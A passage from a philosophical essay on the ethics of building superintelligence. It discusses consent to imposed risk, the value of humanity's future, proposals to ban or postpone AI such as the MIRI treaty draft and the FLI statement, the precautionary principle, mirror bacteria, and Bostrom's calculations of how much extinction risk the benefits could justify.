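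He doesn't say exactly where. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would mean 8,000 deaths on average, which he considers a lot for a single product. But he is reluctant to base a ban on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept up to a 2 per cent chance of extinction from AI, because AI might also save people from other disasters. He calls the highest chance a person would accept their "Faust parameter". Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2 per cent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them.

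The size of the risk can't be all that matters, though. If someone points a revolver with a million chambers and one bullet at a stranger and pulls the trigger for fun, he wrongs the stranger, even though an ordinary driver is more likely to kill somebody in a year.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson offers a better test in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He thinks everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that others may impose a risk on someone when it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Traffic roughly meets this condition, because pedestrians also ride in cars and rely on ambulances, which exposes other people to much the same risks. The man with the revolver doesn't meet it, because the stranger gets nothing from him.

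The way companies now develop AI would have trouble passing Hansson's test. A farmer in Bolivia doesn't expose Altman to any comparable danger in return, and nobody has guaranteed the farmer a share of the profits or the cures. If someone did, the case against the companies would be weaker. In the argument from consent, then, benefits help to excuse a risk only if they go, on fair terms, to the people who bear it, however large the total benefit may be.

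It is also unclear what would count as agreement. Häggström cites Hansson's argument that informed consent, the standard doctors use, doesn't extend well to projects that affect everybody. If each person has a veto, one refusal can stop any large project. If not, people have no right to opt out, and Hansson thinks it would be wrong to call that informed consent. Häggström accepts this and asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. His *Full speed ahead!* (2026) suggests that developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. Häggström criticizes Bostrom, who has compared building it to risky surgery for a fatal condition, for not mentioning consent.

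A majority can't normally consent on behalf of everyone else. If nine patients on a ward vote for an experimental drug, the doctors still may not inject the tenth. But the tenth patient can refuse the drug without taking it away from the others, whereas nobody can opt out of a world with superintelligence. Giving one person a veto would let him decide for everyone too, including people who are dying and would like to take the chance. A vote is a reasonable way to make a decision that has to be the same for everybody, but it doesn't mean that everybody has consented. A woman who voted no can still complain that the others went ahead after she refused, even though they asked her first.

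Even a fair vote would leave some people out. Children have the most years to lose and can't vote, while an 80-year-old with heart disease might reasonably accept a higher risk in return for a quick cure. And nobody can yet tell voters the odds. Häggström reads the polls as showing that a silent majority, at least in the West, would like to slow down. If so, companies can't defend themselves by saying that most people would agree to the risk if asked.

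### Whether the lost future makes extinction worse

People disagree about whether an AI disaster that killed everyone would be worse because nobody would live afterwards. The philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes three main positions. On an "equivalence" view, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. On a "further-loss" view, it is also bad because it prevents everything that would have existed if humanity had survived. Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if humanity no longer existed, though most still condemn bringing that about in any way that makes people suffer or cuts their lives short.

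Equivalence and further-loss views differ on how bad human extinction would be if nobody died early. Suppose everyone freely decides not to have children, and the last person dies peacefully 120 years from now. On an equivalence view, this would not necessarily be bad, but on a further-loss view it could be one of the worst things that ever happened.

The philosopher Derek Parfit, who took a further-loss view, asked people to compare peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war. With today's population, the larger war would kill about 80 million more people than the smaller one. On an equivalence view, that is terrible but far less bad than the nearly 8 billion deaths that occur in both.

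Equivalence and further-loss views both support reducing the risk of extinction. An equivalence theorist can argue that extinction would kill everyone alive, and that people should try hard to prevent these deaths because they would be a catastrophe. This argument is close to Shulman and Thornley's and assumes nothing about the future. A further-loss theorist adds that the future would probably contain a great deal of good. Future benefits then become part of the reason for reducing risk, and the reason is stronger the better the future would be.

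Ordinary people seem to reason this way when reminded of the future. In a 2019 survey by Schubert, Caviola and Faber, which Shulman and Thornley cite, only 23 per cent of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The figure was 50 per cent when the researchers prompted people to think about the long-term consequences, and 77 per cent when they also asked people to suppose that life in the future would be much better than it is now.

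These future benefits don't have to come from the dangerous technology. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that about 500 trillion people would be born if humanity lasted another ten million years at a constant population. He was writing about nuclear war, and his argument doesn't depend on nuclear weapons having any benefits. Someone who wants to protect the future he described could hold the protection view and be content if nobody ever built superintelligence. Bostrom's argument about the galaxies, however, concerns a future that only very advanced technology could bring about. Anyone who wants that future will probably need superintelligence sooner or later, and so comes close to the benefit-based view.

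Shulman and Thornley think a government should not base its policy on the further-loss view, because if the loss of future generations would be overwhelmingly bad, almost any sacrifice by people alive today would be worth a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction. A government might have to cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents could never leave, and voters would soon vote it out.

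They reply, on behalf of people who care about the distant future, that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would achieve nearly as much. The best ways of preventing extinction are also good ways of saving present lives, and each further measure reduces the risk by less. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen escapes and a 10 per cent chance that it then destroys civilization, for a total risk of 1 per cent. Safer laboratories could halve the first chance, and early detection could halve the second. Whichever came first would remove half a percentage point of risk, and the other would remove only a quarter of a point. For measures that mainly help future people, such as refuges where survivors could rebuild, governments could spend whatever citizens are willing to give. If each American gave $5 a year, the total would be $1.65 billion a year.

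This reply works better for wastewater monitoring than for slowing AI. Shulman and Thornley mention paying researchers not to work on dangerous technologies as an example of a costly measure that ordinary cost-benefit analysis might reject. If a long slowdown were the only effective protection against an AI disaster, the two views could lead to very different policies. People alive now would give up years of progress, and most of the beneficiaries would be people not yet born.

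### Holding on to what already exists

Many people feel that something would be wrong even with the peaceful, childless ending, without thinking about trillions of future people. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live a long life, but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die. He expects that most people would be horrified, even though their own lives would be no shorter, and that many would see less point in what they do. A cancer researcher who will not live to see a cure may still find her work worthwhile, but probably not if there will be nobody to cure. Scheffler concludes that much of what matters to people now depends on their confidence that others will live after them.

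This gives present people a stake in the future without assuming that more lives are better. But it doesn't explain what would be wrong with a disaster that people never knew was coming. Scheffler later argued that some reasons to protect humanity don't depend on anyone's attachments. According to *Why prevent human extinction?* (Fanciullo 2024), he thinks the value of humanity itself gives people reason to extend the chain of generations, in conditions that let those generations flourish.

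Johann Frick develops a similar idea in *On the survival of humanity* (2017). He holds that humanity has final value, like a great work of art or a culture, and that the right response to such value is to want humanity to survive. He contrasts this with the view that people should ensure humanity's survival in order to maximize the number of happy lives. Someone who loves a forest wants it to last, but need not think that the world should contain as many forests as possible.

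In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen groups Frick with G. A. Cohen, a socialist philosopher who defended a kind of conservatism late in life. Cohen thought people have a reason to keep a valuable thing even when they could replace it with something slightly better. If a museum burned a good painting in exchange for a slightly better one, the exchange would still involve a loss. A large enough improvement can outweigh this reason, and Cohen did not extend his conservatism to injustice.

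Together these ideas support an argument for mitigation:

1. Humanity, and much that people have made, is valuable as an end.
2. People have reason to keep such things in existence, and not merely to produce as much value as they can.
3. Some technologies could destroy them.
4. So people have reason to reduce that danger, whatever the technologies offer.

This argument is most distinctive when a technology could replace humanity with something better. Suppose an AI company could replace everyone with digital minds that were slightly happier and far more numerous. Someone who cares only about total well-being would have to welcome this, at least if the transition were painless. Cohen's conservatism explains why a person might refuse even if she fully believed the company's forecast.

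In *'Humanity'*, Finneron-Burns objects that humanity can sound like a corporate entity separate from the people who belong to it. She discusses a case of Frick's in which each generation starts from scratch, with no knowledge of any earlier one. Frick says that the human species survives in this case but that much of what we mean by "humanity" does not. One reply to the objection is that Frick means something like a tradition, in which people pass on languages, knowledge and unfinished work. A tradition is no more mysterious than a language, which depends on its speakers but is not identical to any group of them.

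Fanciullo raises a more serious problem. Imagine a future in which everyone's life falls just short of being worth living. Most people would probably prefer extinction to an endless series of such lives. Now suppose the lives improve one at a time, until every life is barely worth living and it seems better for humanity to continue. If only the quality of people's lives counts, continuing becomes better than extinction when the good in those lives outweighs the bad in total. If humanity has an additional value, continuing should become better a little earlier, while the lives are still bad overall. Those people would then seem to suffer for the sake of an abstraction. Frick could say that humanity's value only counts once the lives are good enough, but Fanciullo thinks any such limit would be arbitrary.

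Frick accepts that the reason to preserve humanity can give way when future lives would be very bad, because he wants humanity to flourish, not merely to survive. He could also accept that humanity is worth preserving even if future lives would be slightly more bad than good. People put up with some hardship to keep a language or a family farm going without seeming irrational. The comparison is imperfect, because they choose the hardship for themselves, whereas future people would have no choice. But the argument for mitigation rarely depends on such cases. Unless the future would be about as bad as it is good, the value of humanity and the value of people's lives support the same conclusion about whether to preserve humanity.

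### Protecting people from disease as well

If people deserve protection from AI, they presumably deserve protection from disease too. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, although antibiotics usually cure it. Someone who cares about protecting people but is indifferent to these deaths is not taking her own principle seriously. But tuberculosis can be treated without superintelligence, so these deaths are a weak argument for building it. A disease that doctors could cure only with a dangerous technology is a harder case.

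In cost-benefit analysis, a death from cancer counts at least as much as a death in an AI disaster. The US Environmental Protection Agency has recommended placing a higher value on reducing cancer risks than accidental ones, because cancer is such an unpleasant way to die. Someone who uses this method to decide how to protect people must therefore also count the patients who would die if the technology were slowed. If the cures were close and the risk small, she might have to support building the technology faster.

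Attachment to what exists doesn't settle the question either. Humanity survives the deaths that disease causes every day but would not survive extinction, so Frick's view gives extinction special importance. But a man's dying wife also exists now, and no future person can replace her. Cohen's conservatism is a reason to save her, and it doesn't require anyone to preserve her tumour.

The argument from consent leaves more room for caution. A company imposes the risks of AI on people in a way that nobody imposes cancer on a patient, and most people think it is worse to endanger a stranger than to fail to rescue one. A scientist who refuses to build superintelligence because it might kill everyone is not killing the patients it might have cured.

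A government that forbids others to build AI bears more responsibility, because it prevents a rescue that someone else was willing to attempt. The ban can still be right. The police may stop an ambulance from driving through a crowded market, even if the patient inside will probably die. But they should help clear the street and let the ambulance through as soon as that's done. A protector can accept all this and still give no weight to AI's other benefits, such as cheaper goods, because people who go without them don't need rescuing.

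## Refusing or postponing the technology

People who oppose building a dangerous technology want different things. Some want nobody ever to build it, some want to wait until it is safer, and others want a different technology that would do most of the same good. Many of them want the benefits as much as the developers do, so it is a mistake to treat them all as enemies of progress.

### Never

Bill Joy, an engineer and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made one of the best-known calls to give up a whole class of technologies in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). He worried about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology, which builds things molecule by molecule. Unlike a nuclear bomb, which requires rare materials and explodes once, an engineered plague or a microscopic machine that copies itself might require only knowledge and a small laboratory, and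 it would keep spreading after its release. Joy also expected computers to be powerful enough for intelligent robots by about 2030, and he feared that people would not survive competition with them.

Joy wrote that the three technologies offered "untold promise", including treatments for most diseases and longer lives, but he saw no safe way to get these benefits. One proposal was to release defensive nanomachines that would act as an immune system for the living world. Joy objected that they might attack the life they were meant to protect, as immune systems sometimes do. Another proposal was to settle other planets quickly, which would leave most people behind. He thought the only realistic choice left was "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies and even the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

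This is an argument by elimination, so it would fail if somebody invented a shield that worked. Joy's second argument does not depend on whether such a shield exists. He thought that people's material needs have a limit, and that near-immortality is only one of several utopias they could aim for. This is persuasive about gadgets but much less so about medicine. Joy mentions that his grandfather, a diabetic, benefited greatly from treatments that improved during his lifetime, so his needs had not already been met.

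Joy pointed to biological weapons as evidence that people can give up a technology. The United States abandoned them without waiting for other countries because it realized that the weapons would take enormous effort to create but would then be easy for others to copy. An international convention followed in 1972. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply to Joy, called his thoughts on relinquishment unrealistic. History gives that criticism some support, since the Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme.

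The comparison is also weak because the United States gave up weapons it had little use for, whereas Joy was asking companies and patients to give up profits and cures. He recognized part of this problem. The military and commercial uses of the new technologies are hard to separate, so inspectors would have to look inside ordinary businesses, and he expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy.

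The philosopher Hans Jonas had already proposed a more general rule in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979. He argued that the effects of modern technology reach further into the future than anyone can predict. Because the stakes are so large and the predictions so poor, he thought people should "give the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss" (quoted in Dinneen, 2014, *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*). He based this rule on an absolute prohibition against gambling with the existence of humanity, or with its "essence", whatever the possible benefit.

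Jonas wanted people to imagine disasters deliberately, because he thought they recognize what they don't want much sooner than what they do. Someone who has never thought much about human freedom may discover how much she values it by picturing a world without it. Bertrand (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, traces the duty to protect humanity back to Jonas's philosophy of biology, in which nature has purposes and human beings, as its highest product, are responsible for preserving it. Bertrand doubts that Jonas established this. But a reader could accept the prohibition on other grounds, for instance because she values humanity as Frick does.

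One objection to Jonas's rule is that someone who always believes the gloomier forecast will end up with a distorted picture of the world. The best reply is that the rule can guide decisions without guiding beliefs. An official may restrict a pesticide she thinks is probably harmless, because she would rather restrict a harmless pesticide than allow a harmful one.

Jonas also thought it would be very unjust to mock alarmists when things turn out well, because "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming" (quoted in the Claremont Review of Books). His point is fair when people acted on the warning. If everyone ignored it and nothing happened, the forecast was probably wrong, and people have some reason to trust the next one less.

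The first half of Jonas's prohibition forbids gambling with humanity's existence, so it would no longer apply to superintelligence if researchers could show that the technology posed no such danger. But the second half, about humanity's essence, could support a permanent refusal, because a technology might leave everybody alive and still change human life beyond recognition.

Paul Kingsnorth, an English novelist and former environmental campaigner, makes an objection of this kind today. In *Against the Machine* (2025) he describes AI as the latest stage of a long process that has cut people off from their places, their past and their faith. He worries more that the technology will work than that it will break down, so no safety test could satisfy him. On his view, a perfectly safe system might even do more damage than a dangerous one, because more people would let it into their lives.

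Kingsnorth's objection is a real alternative to both the benefit-based view and the protection view, because it would remain even if there were no risk of an accident. But it is hard to justify imposing it on other people. A man who thinks screens have ruined family life can keep them out of his house, but if he wants to stop a hospital from using AI to find a treatment for leukaemia, he has to explain to the patients why his idea of a good life matters more than their survival. He might answer that he can't keep AI out of his own life if every school and employer adopts it. That is true, and it is a good argument for letting people opt out, but a weaker argument for a ban.

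### Not yet

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares sound close to Joy when they call for an immediate worldwide ban on superintelligence in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), but the book's title omits a condition in their thesis. As quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the thesis is that everyone would die if somebody built superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI. The argument for the ban would no longer hold if both the techniques and the understanding were much better.

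The two men appear to favour building superintelligence eventually. In 2000, Yudkowsky helped found the organization that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), originally to bring superintelligence about sooner. He turned to safety after he came to think that a superintelligence would not be good by default. So some of the people who want the strictest ban may also have the highest hopes for the technology. Bostrom's argument that a small reduction in existential risk is worth an enormous delay would give them a reason to want both a ban now and superintelligence later. They could equally want the ban to save the people alive now, or for both reasons.

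In November 2025, Scher and his colleagues at MIRI published a draft of the treaty that such a ban would need. They think that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable, and that governments already take strict precautions against dangers hundreds of times less likely. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence until developers could build it safely, which might take decades.

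The draft would limit how much computation developers may use to train a model, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Anyone could train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would need approval and monitoring, and above 10²⁴, training would be illegal. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about four times the limit. People could keep using existing models.

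A limit on computation would not be enough, because better methods let developers do more with the same number of operations, so the coalition would also restrict some research. To enforce these limits, it would track down the world's AI chips and inspect the sites that house them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

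The treaty has to cover the whole world because a partial halt would soon lose its effect. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without making others do the same, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

They acknowledge that the plan would give up useful AI capabilities, surrender the American lead and create some openings for authoritarian rule, although they believe the present course creates more such openings. They also say that bans are not usually the best way to deal with a dangerous technology, but they make an exception for superintelligence because they consider it uniquely dangerous. This is an unusual view to find in a proposal for a ban, and it suggests that they do not oppose technology in general.

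A short delay is easy to accept, but a woman of 75 with a failing heart will not live through decades of waiting, so for her the proposal amounts to "never". A supporter of the treaty can reply that she would also die in the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. Whether the wait is worth it depends on how fast research would make the technology safer. Researchers use formal models of delay to try to work this out.

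Someone who never wants superintelligence built could sign the same treaty banning it as someone who wants it in thirty years. They would have nothing to argue about until researchers announced that they knew how to build it safely. The person willing to wait would then want to check the evidence, and the other would want to keep the ban regardless.

### Building something else

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit organization that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published a much shorter demand. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is" both of the following:

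1. "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably"
2. "strong public buy-in"

By July 2026 the Statement had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a similar petition by another group.

The first condition requires scientists to agree that superintelligence will be built safely, not just that it could be. That also depends on how careful the developers are and whether their rivals are rushing them. The second condition reflects the argument from consent, and it could keep the prohibition in force even after scientists had solved every technical problem.

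The Statement's short preamble begins by saying that innovative AI tools "may bring unprecedented health and prosperity", then objects that many leading companies are also trying to build superintelligence. In its press release, the Future of Life Institute adds that AI tools could help solve humanity's most pressing problems. The Statement would therefore postpone superintelligence and welcome other forms of AI in the meantime.

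It is unclear whether this would preserve most of the benefits. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has been very useful to biologists and did not require building a general intelligence first. If similar tools could find most of the cures that people hope for, patients would lose very little without superintelligence. Amodei's forecast suggests otherwise, because it relies on AI to make up for scarce scientific talent, and a program that only predicts protein shapes can't choose which discovery to pursue next. It would be hard to call a system that could do so in every field just a tool.

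It is also hard in practice to tell superintelligence apart from safer tools. If regulators wait until a system is clearly superintelligent, somebody has already built it. The MIRI draft avoids this problem by limiting computation instead, but its limits would also forbid some new models that nobody would call superintelligent. A person who supports a ban for the sake of safer tools has to decide how many useful tools she is willing to lose to it.

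A person's support for a ban is therefore weak evidence of their reasons for it. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, the Statement's signatories are the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, with Nobel laureates, religious leaders and public figures from the left and the right. A cancer researcher could sign it because a catastrophe would end medicine. A bishop might sign because he thinks such a machine would insult human dignity, and privately expect that the conditions for lifting the ban will never be met. A father could sign simply because he doesn't want his children to die.

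The Statement's wording is compatible with all of these grounds. Mowshowitz's title, *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, presents the ban as temporary, but the Statement doesn't say that its conditions must eventually be met. He also reports the organizers' own polling, in which 64 per cent of people agreed with the Statement and 5 per cent supported the status quo. Those figures are evidence of how popular a ban is, but people could have agreed on any of these grounds.

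### The precautionary principle

Many people who want to refuse or postpone a technology appeal to the precautionary principle. Max More opposed a strict version of it, but there are milder ones. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, says only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Almost everyone in the debate about AI could accept that, including people who think a ban would not be cost-effective.

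In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a more definite version, the core precautionary principle. It relies on maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* uses an example to show why nobody should follow maximin all the time. One option is worth 7 if things go well and 6 if they go badly, and another is worth 15 or 5. Someone following maximin would choose the first, because 6 is more than 5. But if things will go well 99 times out of 100, the first option is worth 6.99 on average and the second 14.9, so it would be absurd to give up that much to avoid losing a single point.

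Gardiner therefore limits the rule to cases that meet four conditions, which he takes from the political philosopher John Rawls:

1. The people deciding can't know how likely the outcomes are, or have only very shaky estimates.
2. They care relatively little about anything they might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes they consider are realistic, so only credible threats count.

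Gardiner uses insurance as an everyday example. A family that insures its house pays a premium it will hardly miss to avoid an outcome it could not bear.

Superintelligence plausibly meets the first and third conditions, since nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk and extinction is unacceptable. The fourth is more controversial, but many AI researchers consider the threat credible. The second condition is the hardest to meet, because the benefits Amodei describes are large. A father whose daughter has an incurable disease cares more about a cure than about almost anything he already has. He may not find the guaranteed minimum acceptable either, since it includes her death.

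Critics had raised a similar complaint against Rawls, who used maximin to argue for how a just society should share wealth. Econlib's *Egalitarianism as Prudence* treats his claim that people care very little for gains above the minimum as a special psychological assumption, needed to make rational people choose maximin. The complaint is stronger for AI. Many people could be content with a decent income and no chance of a fortune, but far fewer would be indifferent to another forty years of healthy life.

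The economist Jonathan Aldred reads the second condition in a way that helps the case for refusal. He takes it to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could make up for the risk of them. The father can then want the cure desperately and still accept that it would be wrong to gamble with everyone's life to get it. This position is coherent and close to Jonas's. But it makes the condition a moral judgement on the question in dispute, which is whether the gains can make up for the risk. Someone like Aaronson, who would accept up to a 2 per cent risk of extinction, thinks they can, so the principle can't be used to prove him wrong.

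A different rule, minimax regret, gives missed benefits some weight. Regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best alternative would have, and the rule is to choose the option whose greatest possible regret is smallest. Hansson gives the example of a lake that is dying for unknown reasons. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary, or might fail, and would certainly do some harm to animals that drink the water. Suppose the lake's death counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5. Under maximin, people should leave the lake alone, because the worst result is then −12, compared with −17 if they treat it and it dies anyway. But leaving it alone could turn out up to 7 points worse than treating it, whereas treating it could turn out at most 5 points worse than leaving it alone. Under minimax regret, they should therefore treat it.

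Hansson prefers maximin here because he thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case. Under minimax regret, people should still wait to build AI if the most they could lose by building it is greater than the most they could miss by not building it. Unlike maximin, though, minimax regret requires them to estimate how large the benefits are.

### When doing nothing is also dangerous

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). A strict rule forbids a regulator from approving a new drug until somebody has shown that it is safe. But it also forbids her from blocking the drug, since that could harm patients the drug would have cured, and nobody has shown otherwise. Sunstein thinks such rules seem to guide decisions only because people overlook some dangers, usually those of leaving things as they are.

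The objection also applies to AI. A world without superintelligence still has cancer, nuclear weapons and the risk of an engineered pandemic, and more capable AI might help with all of them. Such a world is therefore not the secure minimum that Gardiner's principle assumes. A ban could also create new dangers if governments used their enforcement powers to spy on their critics.

The philosopher Daniel Steel has a good reply. He requires any version of the principle to be consistent, meaning it must not recommend against the precaution it recommends. People should choose how serious a harm must be to trigger the principle, and how much evidence they need, and then apply the same standard to the precaution. If the principle covers anything that might kill a thousand people, it forbids both building superintelligence and banning it, as Sunstein says. If it covers only credible threats of extinction,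 it may forbid building superintelligence but allow banning it, because it is harder to describe a credible way that waiting would kill everyone.

Refusing a technology could still lead to a catastrophe, such as a pandemic that only superintelligence could have stopped. Someone who finds that as credible as an AI catastrophe gets no guidance from the principle. Sunstein himself accepts a narrow principle against catastrophes, so he and Steel are not far apart. But the reply makes the rule consistent by setting the threshold so high that ordinary deaths from disease no longer trigger it. The father with the sick daughter is entitled to an argument for that threshold that doesn't simply repeat the rule.

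*There is no core to precaution* (2009), a reply to Gardiner, questions whether any single rule captures what people mean by precaution. It describes several precautionary practices in navigation and argues that they can't be ranked as weaker or stronger. A captain in fog might slow down, post a lookout or stay in port, and which of these is most careful depends on the ship and the coast. Similarly, a ban on superintelligence isn't automatically a stronger form of the caution behind testing or pacing, and it could be less careful if it drove the research into secret laboratories.

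### Mirror life

Biologists recently faced a technology that was much easier to refuse. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Nobody can make one yet, but some laboratories had been working towards it.

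In December 2024, 38 scientists, including several who had worked on mirror cells, warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognize many germs by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect mirror bacteria. The viruses that normally kill bacteria probably couldn't infect them either. If mirror bacteria escaped and found enough food, they could spread through people, animals and crops with little to stop them. The scientists concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling new evidence showed that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and asked funders not to support the attempt.

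The scientists also judged the benefits too small to justify the danger. Mirror-image molecules could make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can already produce many of them without a living cell. A mirror bacterium would mainly make production cheaper. The scientists wanted research on the molecules to continue and refused only the bacteria.

Mirror bacteria fit Gardiner's conditions far better than superintelligence does. Nobody knows the odds, the worst outcome is terrible, and the threat has a credible mechanism. Most importantly, people lose very little by settling for the safe minimum. The researchers who changed course deserve some credit for giving up a project they cared about, but no patient needed a cure that only mirror bacteria could provide. Their example is good evidence that scientists can refuse a technology before it exists, but much weaker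 evidence that an industry could do so when it expects trillions of dollars and the end of most diseases.

The refusal to create mirror life is still mostly voluntary. Scientists met in Paris and Manchester during 2025 to discuss what the limits should be, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells. The recommendation isn't binding, and at the end of 2025 no treaty dealt specifically with mirror life.

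Researchers have found it harder to agree on the steps that lead up to a mirror cell. They mainly disagree about the mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machinery that cells use to make proteins. It could produce long mirror-image proteins that chemists struggle to make, some of which might become medicines. It would also bring a mirror bacterium considerably closer. Some scientists want to stop before anyone builds it, while others think that would sacrifice useful research to prevent a danger still many years away.

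## How much risk the benefits could justify

Biologists gave up little by deciding not to create mirror bacteria, but people who decided against superintelligence might be giving up a cure for ageing. Anyone who wants the benefits therefore has to decide how much risk of disaster to accept for them. Nick Bostrom has given two opposing answers. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) counts everyone who might ever live and concludes that a little extra safety is worth an enormous delay. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) counts only people who already exist and finds that launching superintelligence could lengthen their lives on average even if it would probably kill them all.

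### Counting everyone who might ever live

Bostrom assumed that future people would be biological when he estimated that 10¹³ lives are lost for every second of delay. If they could live as simulated minds on computers, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second. This estimate is higher because a star could power about 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain performs about 10¹⁷.

These numbers cancel out, however, when people compare speed with safety. Suppose a good future would be worth V and last L years, with the value spread evenly over them. If p is the chance that humanity gets there, and it arrives d years late, the expected value is about p × V × (1 − d/L). Removing one percentage point of risk adds 0.01 × V, while the delay subtracts p × V × d/L. Both terms contain V, so the comparison is the same whether the future would hold trillions of people or 10³⁸, but it does depend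 on how long the future would last. For a future of a billion years, the gain and the loss are equal when d is ten million years divided by p, which agrees with Bostrom's figure of "over 10 million years" for one percentage point.

At this exchange rate, a delay of thirty years is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by three millionths of a percentage point, a change too small for anyone to measure.

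Bostrom thinks many people who aren't utilitarians should also put safety first, since a longer future would contain more friendship, art and noble character. This applies only if they don't care much less about good things merely because they are far in the future. Bostrom says the argument still works with some discounting of the future, but the amount matters a great deal. At a constant 1 per cent a year, even an endless future is worth only as much as 100 undiscounted years, and removing one percentage point of risk then justifies a delay of about one year. Many philosophers think it is arbitrary to care less about someone because she will be born later, and they can still accept a delay of ten million years for the same reduction in risk.

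Caring about the distant future can be a reason to move faster, because waiting has its own dangers. Bostrom describes a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which humanity is already advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. Faster growth can shorten this dangerous period and so improve the long-run chance of survival, even if it raises the risk for a while.

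Delaying superintelligence is very different from never building it. If people could reach other galaxies only with its help, a permanent ban would be nearly as great a loss as extinction. Someone who gives moral weight to all possible people should then accept a high risk if the only alternative is never building it. But if she could lower the risk by waiting, she should be willing to wait for a very long time.

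### Counting only people who are alive now

About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom thinks this makes it a mistake to compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. A healthy person who refuses to play roulette can expect to go on living, whereas everyone alive today will die within decades unless medicine improves enormously. He compares humanity instead to a patient with severe heart disease. Without a bypass operation, she can expect to live several more months, with a small chance of dying each day. She is much more likely to die on the day of the operation, but if it succeeds, she gains many years in better health.

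Patients sensibly agree to operations like this one, but they decide only for themselves. A launch would expose everyone to the risk, including the people who refused.

To work out how much risk the benefits could justify, Bostrom compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without it, because life expectancy at birth is about 73 worldwide and the median age is a little over 30. He supposes that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is about 0.07 per cent. At that rate, a person would live about another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

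Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching then raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

Dividing both sides by 1,400 gives 1 − x > 0.029, so x must be below about 97 per cent.

The same reasoning works for other assumptions. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence (the background hazard) and m₁ the yearly chance after a successful launch. If the chance stays constant, life expectancy is 1/m₀ in one case and 1/m₁ in the other. Let q₀ and q₁ be positive numbers for how good a year of life is before and after. Launching is better if (1 − x) × q₁/m₁ > q₀/m₀, which means

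x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

This limit depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence cured some diseases but did little about ageing, remaining life might rise from 40 years to only 60. The condition is then (1 − x) × 60 > 40, so the highest worthwhile risk falls to 33 per cent.

The limits also depend on how people value distant years. Bostrom's simplest model values a year of life in the 29th century as much as next year. His later models let people discount the future, with 3 per cent a year as a medium rate, and give extra years diminishing returns. Both ideas also apply to the choice between now and never. Discounting at a rate r replaces m₀ and m₁ in the formula with m₀ + r and m₁ + r. For diminishing returns, Bostrom uses a value from health economics that makes a life of L years worth L to the power 0.74. The limits are then as follows.

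| Assumption | If people would live 1,400 more years | If people would live 60 more years |
|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 97% | 33% |
| Life after the launch is twice as good | 99% | 67% |
| Extra years bring diminishing returns | 93% | 26% |
| People discount future years at 3% a year | 44% | 15% |

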